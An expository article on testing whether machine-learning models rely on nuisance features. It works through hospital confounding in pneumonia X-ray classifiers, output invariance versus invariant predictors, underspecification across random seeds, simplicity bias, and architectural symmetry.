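# Testing whether a machine-learning model depends on features that should not matter

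## Two questions about a trained model: does it perform well, and what does it depend on?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, and its developers usually judge it by its score on examples that were not used in the fitting. A model can score well and still base its answers on something irrelevant to the task, such as the hospital that produced an X-ray or the name on a job application. Researchers discuss this problem under names such as spurious correlation, shortcut learning and dataset bias, and they have devised tests for it that go beyond scoring the model on new examples.

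### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays also works at hospitals that supplied none of its training images. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a convolutional neural network, then the standard image classifier, on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai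 and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The size of that drop is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the external score runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons, but networks trained only on NIH images or only on Mount Sinai images did about as well on the Indiana images as on images from the hospital that supplied their training data.

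The pooled network could also use the hospital an image came from as a clue, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. On each hospital separately, the pooled network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), close to the 0.802 and 0.750 of the networks trained on just one hospital. So pooling made the network almost no better at separating sick lungs from healthy ones within a hospital, and most of the rise to 0.931 probably came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's.

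The pneumonia classifier could depend on the hospital system only if the image contained enough information to identify it. A second network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right on 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Because this network was separate from the pneumonia classifier, its accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier used the same information.

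Zech and colleagues came closer to showing what a model depends on with an experiment. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each of two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new Mount Sinai and NIH patients | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
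| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the balanced cohort, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict pneumonia, and the internal and Indiana scores are similar. In the first row, 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai, and the internal score is 0.16 higher than in the balanced cohort while the Indiana score is 0.09 lower. There are so few Indiana cases that the exact order of the Indiana scores is uncertain, but the difference between the internal and Indiana scores was statistically significant in every cohort except the balanced one. The network with the highest internal score had the lowest Indiana score, so a developer who saw only the internal scores would have picked it.

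The 2018 network is long out of date, but X-ray images still contain signs of the hospital they came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took four large public X-ray collections, gave all the images the same file format and size, and blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the tissue around them. A network still named the source collection with 98.96% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. A token in the corner cannot explain this result, because the corners were blacked out. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four such collections and found that they performed substantially worse on the other three. Some of that drop may come from the labels rather than from reliance on the source, because software extracted the labels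 from radiologists' reports by different rules in different collections.

### The terms, and the two questions

In the 2018 case, the training data are the X-rays from which the network learned. Each X-ray has a label, either pneumonia or no pneumonia, which is the answer the model should give. A loss is a number that increases as the model's output gets further from the label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model to make the average loss on the training data small. A distribution assigns a probability to every combination of input and label, so it determines how common pneumonia is, what the images look like and how the images relate to the labels.

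A held-out test scores the model on examples that the developers kept out of training but that come from the same distribution as the training data. Zech and colleagues set aside 20% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for this test. A held-out test is the most common kind of fixed-variable test, which uses new cases but keeps the chosen input variables and their joint distribution the same.

A core feature is a property of the input that should determine the answer, here the state of the lungs. A nuisance feature is a property that should not affect the answer, such as the scanner or the hospital. A spurious correlation is a correlation between a nuisance feature and the label that holds in some data but can fail in other data. An environment is a source of data with its own joint distribution of features and labels, such as one hospital. A spurious correlation is a property of the data,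 and a model trained on that data may or may not learn to depend on it.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, put this into a formula. Write $y$ for the label, $z$ for the nuisance and $x$ for the input. They consider a family of distributions, with one member for each value of an index $D$:

$$p_D(y, z, x) = p(y)\, p_D(z \mid y)\, p(x \mid z, y)$$

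Only the middle factor depends on the index, so members of the family differ only in how often a pneumonia patient comes from one hospital or the other. The frequency of pneumonia and the way illness and hospital together produce an image stay fixed. The five cohorts in the table are nearly such a family. Puli and colleagues also point out that any single distribution has just one link between illness and hospital, so training data from one distribution cannot show that the link may change.

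The hospital is useful evidence of pneumonia. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. A model that ignored the hospital would therefore do worse at ranking the pooled patients of these two hospitals. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where the patient is and wants the model to assess the lungs. A doctor who relies on a score that also reflects the location counts the same fact twice. The hospital is a nuisance because of what the doctor needs from the model, not because of anything in the images.

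Whether a trained model $f$ performs well is a separate question from what it depends on. Performance can be measured by how often the model is right on new examples from a stated distribution, or by its expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ from that distribution. A held-out test estimates this directly, and the estimate improves with more examples.

The other is whether the model's output would change if only the nuisance changed. It concerns a pair of images that no archive holds: one patient, with the same lungs at the same moment, on Mount Sinai's scanner and on NIH's. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been had the nuisance taken the value $z$ and all else stayed the same. A model has output invariance, which they call counterfactual invariance,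 if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$, leaving aside cases of probability zero. No label appears in this condition. A model that answers "no pneumonia" to everything satisfies it perfectly, which is why nobody should ask the second question alone. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, accordingly distinguish invariance tests, which change something that should be irrelevant to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip it. The constant model passes every test of the first sort and fails every test of the second.

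Knowing that a model performs well is not enough to determine what it depends on. The next section uses a small worked example to show exactly why.

### What "should not matter" can mean

Veitch and colleagues describe a spurious correlation informally as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Analysts have different reasons for thinking so. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and recorded the reasons given for objecting to a correlation. The most common reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to other data (44% of papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), social or ethical harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could be counted under more than one reason. Only 12 papers (4%) used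 the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. The coding rests on the judgement of two authors, with one assistant, but a few doubtful cases could not explain why so few papers used the causal definition.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on irrelevant features or behaves unlike humans only after someone specifies what is relevant or what humans do. The other reasons for saying a feature should not matter are more definite.

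A link may be spurious because it is unstable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In its example, a classifier trained on images of cows mostly in green pastures and camels mostly in deserts fails on cows at the beach.

A feature may also predict the label without having a causal effect on it. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) gives the example of the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review in that set. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review just as positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it less positive, so only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense.

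Using the link between a nuisance feature and the label may also be unfair, even where it predicts well. Veitch and colleagues note that when the nuisance is a protected attribute such as sex or race, output invariance coincides with what the fairness literature calls counterfactual fairness.

A filter for abusive comments shows how these senses disagree. Minority groups attract a great deal of abuse online, so words like "gay" correlate with the label "toxic". Bell and Wang call this correlation non-spurious because it is true and stable. It fails the causal standard, though, because "my gay neighbour fixed the fence" is no more abusive than the same sentence about a tall neighbour. A filter that uses the correlation removes harmless comments by and about the people it should protect. A test on data from another website might well miss this problem, because the correlation holds there too.

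Eisenstein gives a reason why unstable features and non-causal features are usually the same ones. Complex systems consist of fairly independent parts, and a change of setting tends to alter only a few of them at a time. For example, how often people praise pizza varies from place to place, but "amazing" is a positive word nearly everywhere. Medicine has exceptions, and Zech and colleagues mention the collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier could learn to detect the tube and perform well at many hospitals, because doctors everywhere insert tubes. In an emergency department, it would miss the patients who still need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

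In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) observe that the right answer depends on many of the features that researchers label spurious. The word "not" alone is a poor guide to a review's sentiment, and a model that relies only on it deserves criticism. Yet deleting "not" from "the food was not good" reverses the meaning, so the output should change too. Joshi, Pan and He think such features are more common in language tasks than features on which the label does not depend. Output invariance is the wrong requirement for them, because the model should use them together with their context.

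None of this can be determined from the data alone. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without knowledge of the subject, and Bell and Wang reach a similar conclusion from their survey. The analyst has to name the nuisance and state the objection to it before choosing a test, because a model can pass a test for instability but fail one for unfairness.

### Output invariance and invariant predictors

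The word "invariant" has a second technical use. Arjovsky and colleagues start from several environments and write $R^e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into some summary of it, and a classifier $w$ turns the summary into an answer. The combination $w \circ \Phi$ is an invariant predictor if the one classifier $w$ is optimal for that summary in every environment at once:

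$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e$$

For the usual losses, this amounts to requiring that inputs with the same summary have the same average label in every environment.

In the cow example, 80% of the cow pictures in one country have a green background, compared with 90% in another. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that 20% of the camel pictures in the first country and 10% in the second have a green background. Then a picture with a green background shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. If the summary is the background colour, there is no invariant predictor, because no single probability is the best answer in both countries. There is one if the summary is the animal's shape and shape indicates the species equally well in both countries.

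A model has output invariance if it gives the same output for inputs that differ only in the nuisance, which can be tested without labels or a second environment. It is an invariant predictor if the relation between its summary of the input and the labels stays the same across environments. Checking this requires no altered inputs. A model can have either property without the other, as later experiments with invariant risk minimisation confirm.

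## What a test on fresh draws measures, and what it cannot show

The expected loss that a held-out test estimates depends on the distribution $P$ that supplies the cases. Statisticians call it the risk of the model $f$ under $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, $r$. Developers estimate it by averaging the loss over $n$ fresh cases. The standard error of that average (roughly, its typical distance from the true value) is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good held-out score as a guarantee about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The guarantee applies only to average performance on that distribution.

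### Two models with the same score

Suppose half the X-rays in a set show pneumonia. Each image may contain a certain sign in the lungs, a hospital's marker, both, or neither. The sign and the marker each match the label in 95% of cases and are independent given the label. Model A uses only the sign to predict the label, and model B uses only the marker.

| Sign matches label | Marker matches label | Share of cases | Model A | Model B |
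|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 90.25% | right | right |
| yes | no | 4.75% | right | wrong |
| no | yes | 4.75% | wrong | right |
| no | no | 0.25% | wrong | wrong |

Both models have an accuracy of 95%. With 10,000 test cases, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a developer would see two scores very close to 95% and have no reason to prefer either model. A larger test would not reveal a difference in accuracy either. Yet the models give different answers on 9.5% of cases, about 950 of the 10,000. A is right on half of those and B on the other half.

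For any two models $f$ and $g$, the error rates satisfy

$$|R_P(f) - R_P(g)| \le P(f(X) \ne g(X))$$

When the two models give the same answer to a case, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree can affect the difference between their error counts, each by at most one. Their error rates can therefore differ by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. For A and B that limit is 9.5 points, but the actual difference is zero because they make equally many errors on those cases.

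The bound matters most when its right-hand side is zero. Two models that agree on every input with positive probability under $P$ have exactly the same error rate, and the same risk under any other loss. They may still give opposite answers on inputs that never occur under $P$, but no number of draws from $P$ can reveal the difference.

### How the marker varies in the test data

Whether fresh cases can reveal a dependence on the marker depends on how the marker varies among them.

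If every test image comes from a hospital that uses no marker, the test cannot distinguish a model that relies only on signs of pneumonia in the lungs from one that also predicts pneumonia whenever a marker is present. D'Amour and colleagues found something like this with photographs of the retina. They trained ten networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, changing only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The networks' AUCs varied significantly more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) on all four familiar camera types, so a test limited to those cameras would have missed the clear difference in their calibration on the new one.

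The marker may also vary but always agree with the lung sign. Models A and B then give the same output on every case, so their results match in every subgroup. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) deliberately uses training data of this kind, with a shortcut that always agrees with the right answer. Accuracy on fresh draws then shows only whether a model can learn the distribution. To find out which rule the model learned, the experimenters use other cases, where the shortcut and the right answer differ.

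When the marker is constant or fully tied to the sign, no statistical analysis of the test results can show whether a model depends on the marker, because a model that depends on it and one that ignores it produce identical results. D'Amour and colleagues call this condition a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference that means some combinations of features never occur. An investigator needs more than draws from $P$, such as altered inputs, data from another hospital or a way to inspect the model's internals.

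In the worked example, however, the marker varies partly on its own, and all four combinations of sign and marker occur. The dependence is therefore visible in the test cases, and only the average hides it. Of 10,000 cases, about 500 have a marker that contradicts the label. Model A is right on 95% of those 500 and model B on none. On the other 9,500, A is again right on 95% and B on all, so both models are right on about 95% overall.

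The analyst has to split the cases by marker and label together. With a split by marker alone, model B's accuracy is 95% on both marked and unmarked images, so equal accuracy at every hospital is no evidence that a model ignores the hospital. A ranking measure such as AUC would reveal B's reliance on the marker even without the split by label, because B gives the same output to every patient with the same marker and so has an AUC of 0.5 among those patients. This is why the AUCs within each hospital in the study by Zech and colleagues were more informative than the pooled one.

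Splitting the results works only if someone recorded the marker and the rare group is large enough. If the marker matched the label 99.9% of the time, a test of 10,000 cases would include about ten where the two disagreed. A gap between groups can also arise because patients whose marker contradicts their label are harder to diagnose for medical reasons. Changing the marker on the same image avoids that problem.

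### Why ordinary training uses the marker

Giving a model both the sign and the marker does not improve its accuracy. When they disagree, each label is equally likely, so the best possible accuracy is still 95%. But classifiers usually train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A model that has only the sign does best by giving its answer a probability of 95%, and its expected log loss is

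$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.199 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A model that also has the marker can do better. The two clues agree in 90.5% of cases, and then their shared answer is right with probability $0.9025/0.905$, or about 99.7%. In the remaining 9.5% the best stated probability is 50%. The expected log loss falls to about 0.083 nats.

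Adding the marker cuts the loss by more than half without raising accuracy. The model with the lowest log loss, which ordinary training is meant to find, is neither A nor B. It gives the sign and the marker equal weight because they are equally informative.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can come to depend on the wrong feature. In a structural failure, the best predictor under $P$ has to use the nuisance, so every well-trained model will use it. In underspecification, many models have nearly the same risk, and some of them depend on the right features, but the training procedure does not favor those. The worked example is a structural failure if the criterion is log loss, but a case of underspecification if it is accuracy, where A, B and the combined model tie at 95%.

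### Simplicity bias

Training favors some tied models over others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with several features that each predict the label, then checked which features neural networks used. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed for a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature alone allows.

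In their image task, Shah and colleagues trained four standard image classifiers on 50,000 pictures, each with a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph. Pictures in one class pair a 0 with a car, and pictures in the other pair a 1 with a truck. All four classifiers reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. Replacing the photographs had no effect on the outputs, while replacing the digits lowered accuracy to chance. The photographs contained enough information to classify most pictures, since one of the same network designs reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

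The preference was just as strong in artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which was enough to determine the label. It persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. When a simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and several complex ones each allowed 100%, networks used only the simple one and scored about 95% on fresh cases. The same kinds of network scored 100% when the data did not include the simple feature. A held-out test score reflects the five lost points, but a developer could easily mistake them for noise in the labels.

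Shah and colleagues designed these tasks to isolate the effect, and they caution that their failure to remove it by tuning the training settings does not prove that it can't be removed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) supports this caution. It reports that, on the digit-and-vehicle task, a method based on the network's spectral structure generally finds networks that do use the vehicle.

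LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved the preference for one kind of two-layer network. Each input is a list of $d$ entries, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry is useful without the other. The third entry is the nuisance, which agrees with the label with probability $1-\lambda$. The network trains on enough data that it would learn the two-entry rule if the nuisance were absent. If $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough as $d$ grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on cases where the nuisance agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees.

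Because the disagreeing cases become vanishingly rare, the average accuracy also tends to 100%. This network would score almost perfectly on a held-out test, although it is wrong on nearly every case that could show whether it had learned the rule. The proof doesn't cover a nuisance that disagrees with the label at a fixed rate, say 10% of the time. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network then eventually learns the rule too, while still using the nuisance.

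A stronger spurious correlation doesn't always make a model generalise worse. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained very small models on tasks with a built-in shortcut. Models with one layer kept relying on the shortcut, but models with two layers generalised more often as the imbalance grew. The best configuration reached a generalisation rate of 77% at an imbalance ratio of 0.9. The effect of imbalance depends on the network's depth, so a developer can't infer which features a network uses from the strength of the correlation alone.

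Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature easy to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks learn certain features first because those features vary most in the raw data. In its test on coloured digits, colour alone accounted for about 25% of the variance.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the choice depends on the amount of training data. They treat learning as compression, in which a good model gives a short description of the labels but the model itself also takes space to describe. With $N$ training cases, the ideal learner picks

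$$\hat{p}_N = \arg\min_p \left[\, L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x) \,\right]$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra log loss per case compared with the true probabilities $p^*$. When $N$ is small the description length dominates and a crude rule wins. As $N$ grows, more complicated rules become worth their cost. In the sign-and-marker example, ignoring the marker costs about 0.115 nats per case. With 1,000 training cases the total cost is 115 nats, so the ideal learner adds the marker if its rule takes less than that to describe.

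Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. The digits had colours that correlated with the label, and the images also had watermarks that revealed which environment they came from. When colour was the competing clue, networks relied on colour with little data and on the digit's shape with more. When the watermarks were the competing clue, networks relied on shape most at an intermediate amount of data, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. Across the configurations tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The features in this benchmark are much easier to separate than those in ordinary photographs, so the numbers won't apply directly to them. Still, the watermark result is a reason for caution about held-out scores, because when a developer adds data and the loss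 falls, the network may have started relying on a new nuisance feature.

### Underspecification

In the tasks of Shah and colleagues, training reliably produced models that relied on the same feature. D'Amour and colleagues found that training can also produce models that behave differently by chance. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices in training. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

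Even on the ordinary test images, two copies disagreed 16% of the time on average. Like models A and B, they had almost the same score but made some of their errors on different images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions, they disagreed 51% of the time.

Pixelation makes an image harder to recognise, so these results don't isolate dependence on a nuisance. Another of their experiments comes closer. They trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then trained 20 copies of each version to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models' ratings correlated well with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. For a range of professions, the researchers then measured how much more similar each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They compared that difference with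 the actual percentage of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. The models' use of gender stereotypes thus ranged from weak to strong, although they agreed with human ratings almost equally well.

An easy check is therefore to retrain the model several times and compare how the copies behave on unusual inputs. Differences are good evidence that the data and training procedure don't determine which features the model relies on. Agreement is less informative, because the copies may all rely on the same simple nuisance feature, as the digit-and-vehicle networks did.

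More recent experiments have used larger pools of models. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks while varying only the initial weights, the order of the data or dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They found that even when networks with similar accuracy gave the same answer to the same input, attribution methods could credit that answer to different features. These methods score how much each part of the input contributed, but the researchers do not treat the scores as proof of how a network works internally. Varying the initial weights often produced more disagreement between predictions than varying the data order or dropout, even though it left fewer networks close to the best accuracy.

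Chance also affects language models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the networks on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of networks that could handle the longer sums and one of networks that mostly could not. Single-layer networks all failed on the longer sums, despite perfect accuracy on the lengths they had trained on.

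Zhao and colleagues then took two small published language models, reset their final layers at random 80 times and continued training on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter model again split into two clusters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above chance. For this skill, the larger model's results no longer depended on the random reset, but the experiment doesn't test whether greater size has the same effect on reliance on a nuisance.

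*PolyPythias* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. It compared fifty training runs of language models and found that models of the same size trained with different seeds generally had similar accuracy on common benchmarks. The only two outliers had sudden spikes in their training loss. But training can be underspecified even when average scores are similar, as the 50 ImageNet classifiers show. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence researchers need before claiming that one model beats another.

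### Why one distribution cannot guarantee a robust model

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that no training method can solve this in general by extracting more from the same data. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of distributions, differing only in the link between the label and the nuisance, on which the algorithm fails. Given unlimited inputs and labels from a single member, it can't do better than 50% accuracy on some other member, even though one predictor has 90% accuracy on every member.

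In the proof, Puli and colleagues first construct two families such that no model can beat 50% on every member of both. Then they show that one member of each family has the same distribution of inputs and labels. Training data from that distribution cannot be used to identify the family, so any model an algorithm returns will fail to beat 50% on some member of at least one family.

For example, to a learning algorithm the sign and the marker are two columns of zeros and ones, and swapping the columns leaves the distribution unchanged. The original data belong to two families of distributions. In one family, the first column matches the label 95% of the time in every distribution, while the second column's match rate varies. In the other, the columns' roles are reversed.

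Consider three distributions: the original one, one in which the second column always contradicts the label, and one in which the first column always does. In the last two, the other column still matches the label 95% of the time. Let $r$ be how often a model answers against the columns when they agree. A model that follows the first column in a share $q$ of disagreements follows the second in a share $1-q$. The model's three accuracies are

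$$0.95 - 0.9r, \qquad 0.95q + 0.05r, \qquad 0.95(1-q) + 0.05r$$

The first accuracy can exceed 50% only if $r$ is below one half. The other two add up to $0.95 + 0.1r$, so both can exceed 50% only if $r$ is above one half. No model can meet both requirements, so every model does no better than chance on at least one of the three distributions. But someone who knows which column describes the lungs can choose a rule that is right 95% of the time on every distribution in the corresponding family.

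The theorem is about the worst case. It rules out a guarantee based on one distribution and no further assumptions. It doesn't imply that a network will fail at the next hospital, because the network's bias towards simple features may happen to favour the core feature. A guarantee needs extra information, such as a record of the nuisance for each training case or data from several environments. Puli and colleagues use inputs in which they have destroyed the core feature, for example by scrambling patches of an image. If a model can still predict the label from the scrambled image, it must be using the nuisance.

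### Accuracy from mostly irrelevant variables

A model may even need to depend on variables unrelated to the label. *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (Helmbold and Long, 2012) gives an example with 100,000 yes-or-no variables. The 1,000 relevant ones each predict the label correctly 60% of the time, half of them directly and half after swapping yes and no. The other 99,000 are coin flips. The learner gets 100 training cases, keeps every variable or reversed variable that matches the label in more than a chosen share of them, and predicts by a majority vote of those it kept.

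Suppose the learner requires agreement in at least 60 of the 100 cases. About 540 of the relevant variables qualify, but so do about 5,600 irrelevant ones, by luck. Roughly nine tenths of the votes then come from irrelevant variables, but the combined vote is still right on about 92% of fresh cases, because the irrelevant votes largely cancel while the relevant ones add up. If the learner requires 70 agreements instead, about 25 relevant and 8 irrelevant variables remain, and accuracy drops to around 80%. In Helmbold and Long's simulations, too, the most accurate model in each run consisted overwhelmingly of irrelevant variables.

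They also give a general bound. If $k$ of the $n$ voters are right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\gamma$, the rest are coin flips, and all are independent given the label, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

$$\exp\left(\frac{-2\gamma^2k^2}{n}\right)$$

With 1,000 relevant voters of this quality among 5,000, the error is below 2%. The calculation squares the number of relevant voters but not the total number of voters, so a minority of relevant voters can be enough.

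Helmbold and Long also prove a converse. Suppose that, on average, at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the variables in an algorithm's models are relevant. In a certain limit of many variables and weak signals, that algorithm's error is at least $\lambda/4$, while the error of the less selective vote goes to zero. The result requires the irrelevant variables to be mostly independent of one another, since a large group that always voted together could outvote the relevant ones. But in the tasks it applies to, which have many weak clues and little data, a high score is no evidence that the model's inputs matter, and the developer cannot remove the irrelevant ones without losing accuracy.

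### When a helpful nuisance is worth using

One objection to discouraging a model from using the marker is that the marker can improve predictions on fresh cases. In the worked example, using the marker leaves accuracy at 95% but helps identify doubtful cases, which a model that reads only the sign cannot do. A hospital could send the 9.5% of patients whose sign and marker disagree to a radiologist and let the model decide the rest, where it would be right 99.7% of the time. The digit experiments of Marty and colleagues also support the objection, because the networks that used watermarks predicted better as long as the mix of environments stayed the same.

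This argument is sound if future patients come from the same distribution, including the same link between hospital and illness. The marker must also be available when the model makes its prediction, and must not be a product of the judgement the model is supposed to provide. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they considered cancerous. In archived images the ink is excellent evidence, since the doctor may have known things the photograph doesn't show. But a model that helps make the diagnosis will often see the lesion before anyone has marked it.

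Even a stable, available marker can be the wrong thing to use, as with the doctor who would count the hospital twice. If the objection to a feature is that using it is unfair, improving the predictions does not resolve it.

When several models tie on fresh cases, a developer can choose one that ignores the nuisance without lowering the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues take their results to suggest that developers can often impose such requirements and still score as well. Model A is as accurate as any model that uses the marker, so it is good enough for a developer who needs only a yes or no for each patient. Its probabilities score 0.115 nats per case worse, which matters to a developer who needs them to be reliable.

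## Leaving features out at design time, and why their influence can remain

The most direct way to keep a model from using a nuisance feature is to leave that feature out of its inputs. For example, a lender that must not consider sex can train its model on a table without a column for sex. A feature's direct influence is the change in output when that feature changes and all other inputs stay fixed. If the model is a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_k)$ and the nuisance is not one of the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$, then changing the nuisance while those inputs stay fixed does not change the output, so the nuisance has no direct influence.

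If a model does not take a feature as input, changing that feature while the other inputs stay the same cannot change the model's output. This follows from the form of the function, so no test is needed. It holds for every input and distribution, including combinations of features that never occurred in the training data, which no number of new test cases could guarantee. In practice, however, the other inputs often change along with the nuisance feature, so the guarantee often does not apply.

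### Symmetry built into the architecture

Designers can give a similar guarantee for some nuisances that have no column, such as the orientation of an image. Write $gx$ for the image $x$ after a transformation $g$, and let $G$ contain the four quarter turns, including the one that leaves the image alone. Take any network $h$ and average its output over all four turned copies:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} h(gx)$$

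Turning the image before it enters the model only changes the order of the four terms, so $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every image. Networks with invariant weight-tying get the same invariance inside a layer by applying the same weights to every turned version and pooling the results.

The usual alternative is data augmentation, in which an ordinary network trains on randomly rotated copies of the images and has to learn that orientation is irrelevant. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches on handwritten digits, along with a third that adds a penalty to the loss whenever rotating an image changes the network's output.

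| Method | Accuracy | Change in raw output when the image turns | Similarity of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-tying | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The augmented network was almost as accurate as the weight-tied one, and its probabilities hardly changed when the image was rotated. But its raw outputs, the numbers that the network converts into probabilities, changed a great deal. Its saliency maps, which mark the parts of the image that an attribution method credits with the answer, also highlighted different parts of the digit at different orientations. The network seems to have learned a separate way of recognising each orientation.

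This matters when the data change. Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, and the invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated rapidly even under a slight blend. The weight-tied network's invariance does not depend on the data. The invariance learned with the penalty also held up well under the blend, but the penalty lowered accuracy on the original digits by about six points. They also prove that, for a linear network, training on the penalty alone can never increase the largest factor by which the network stretches any input. In their experiments, the penalised networks became less sensitive to every kind of change, including changes that matter for the answer.

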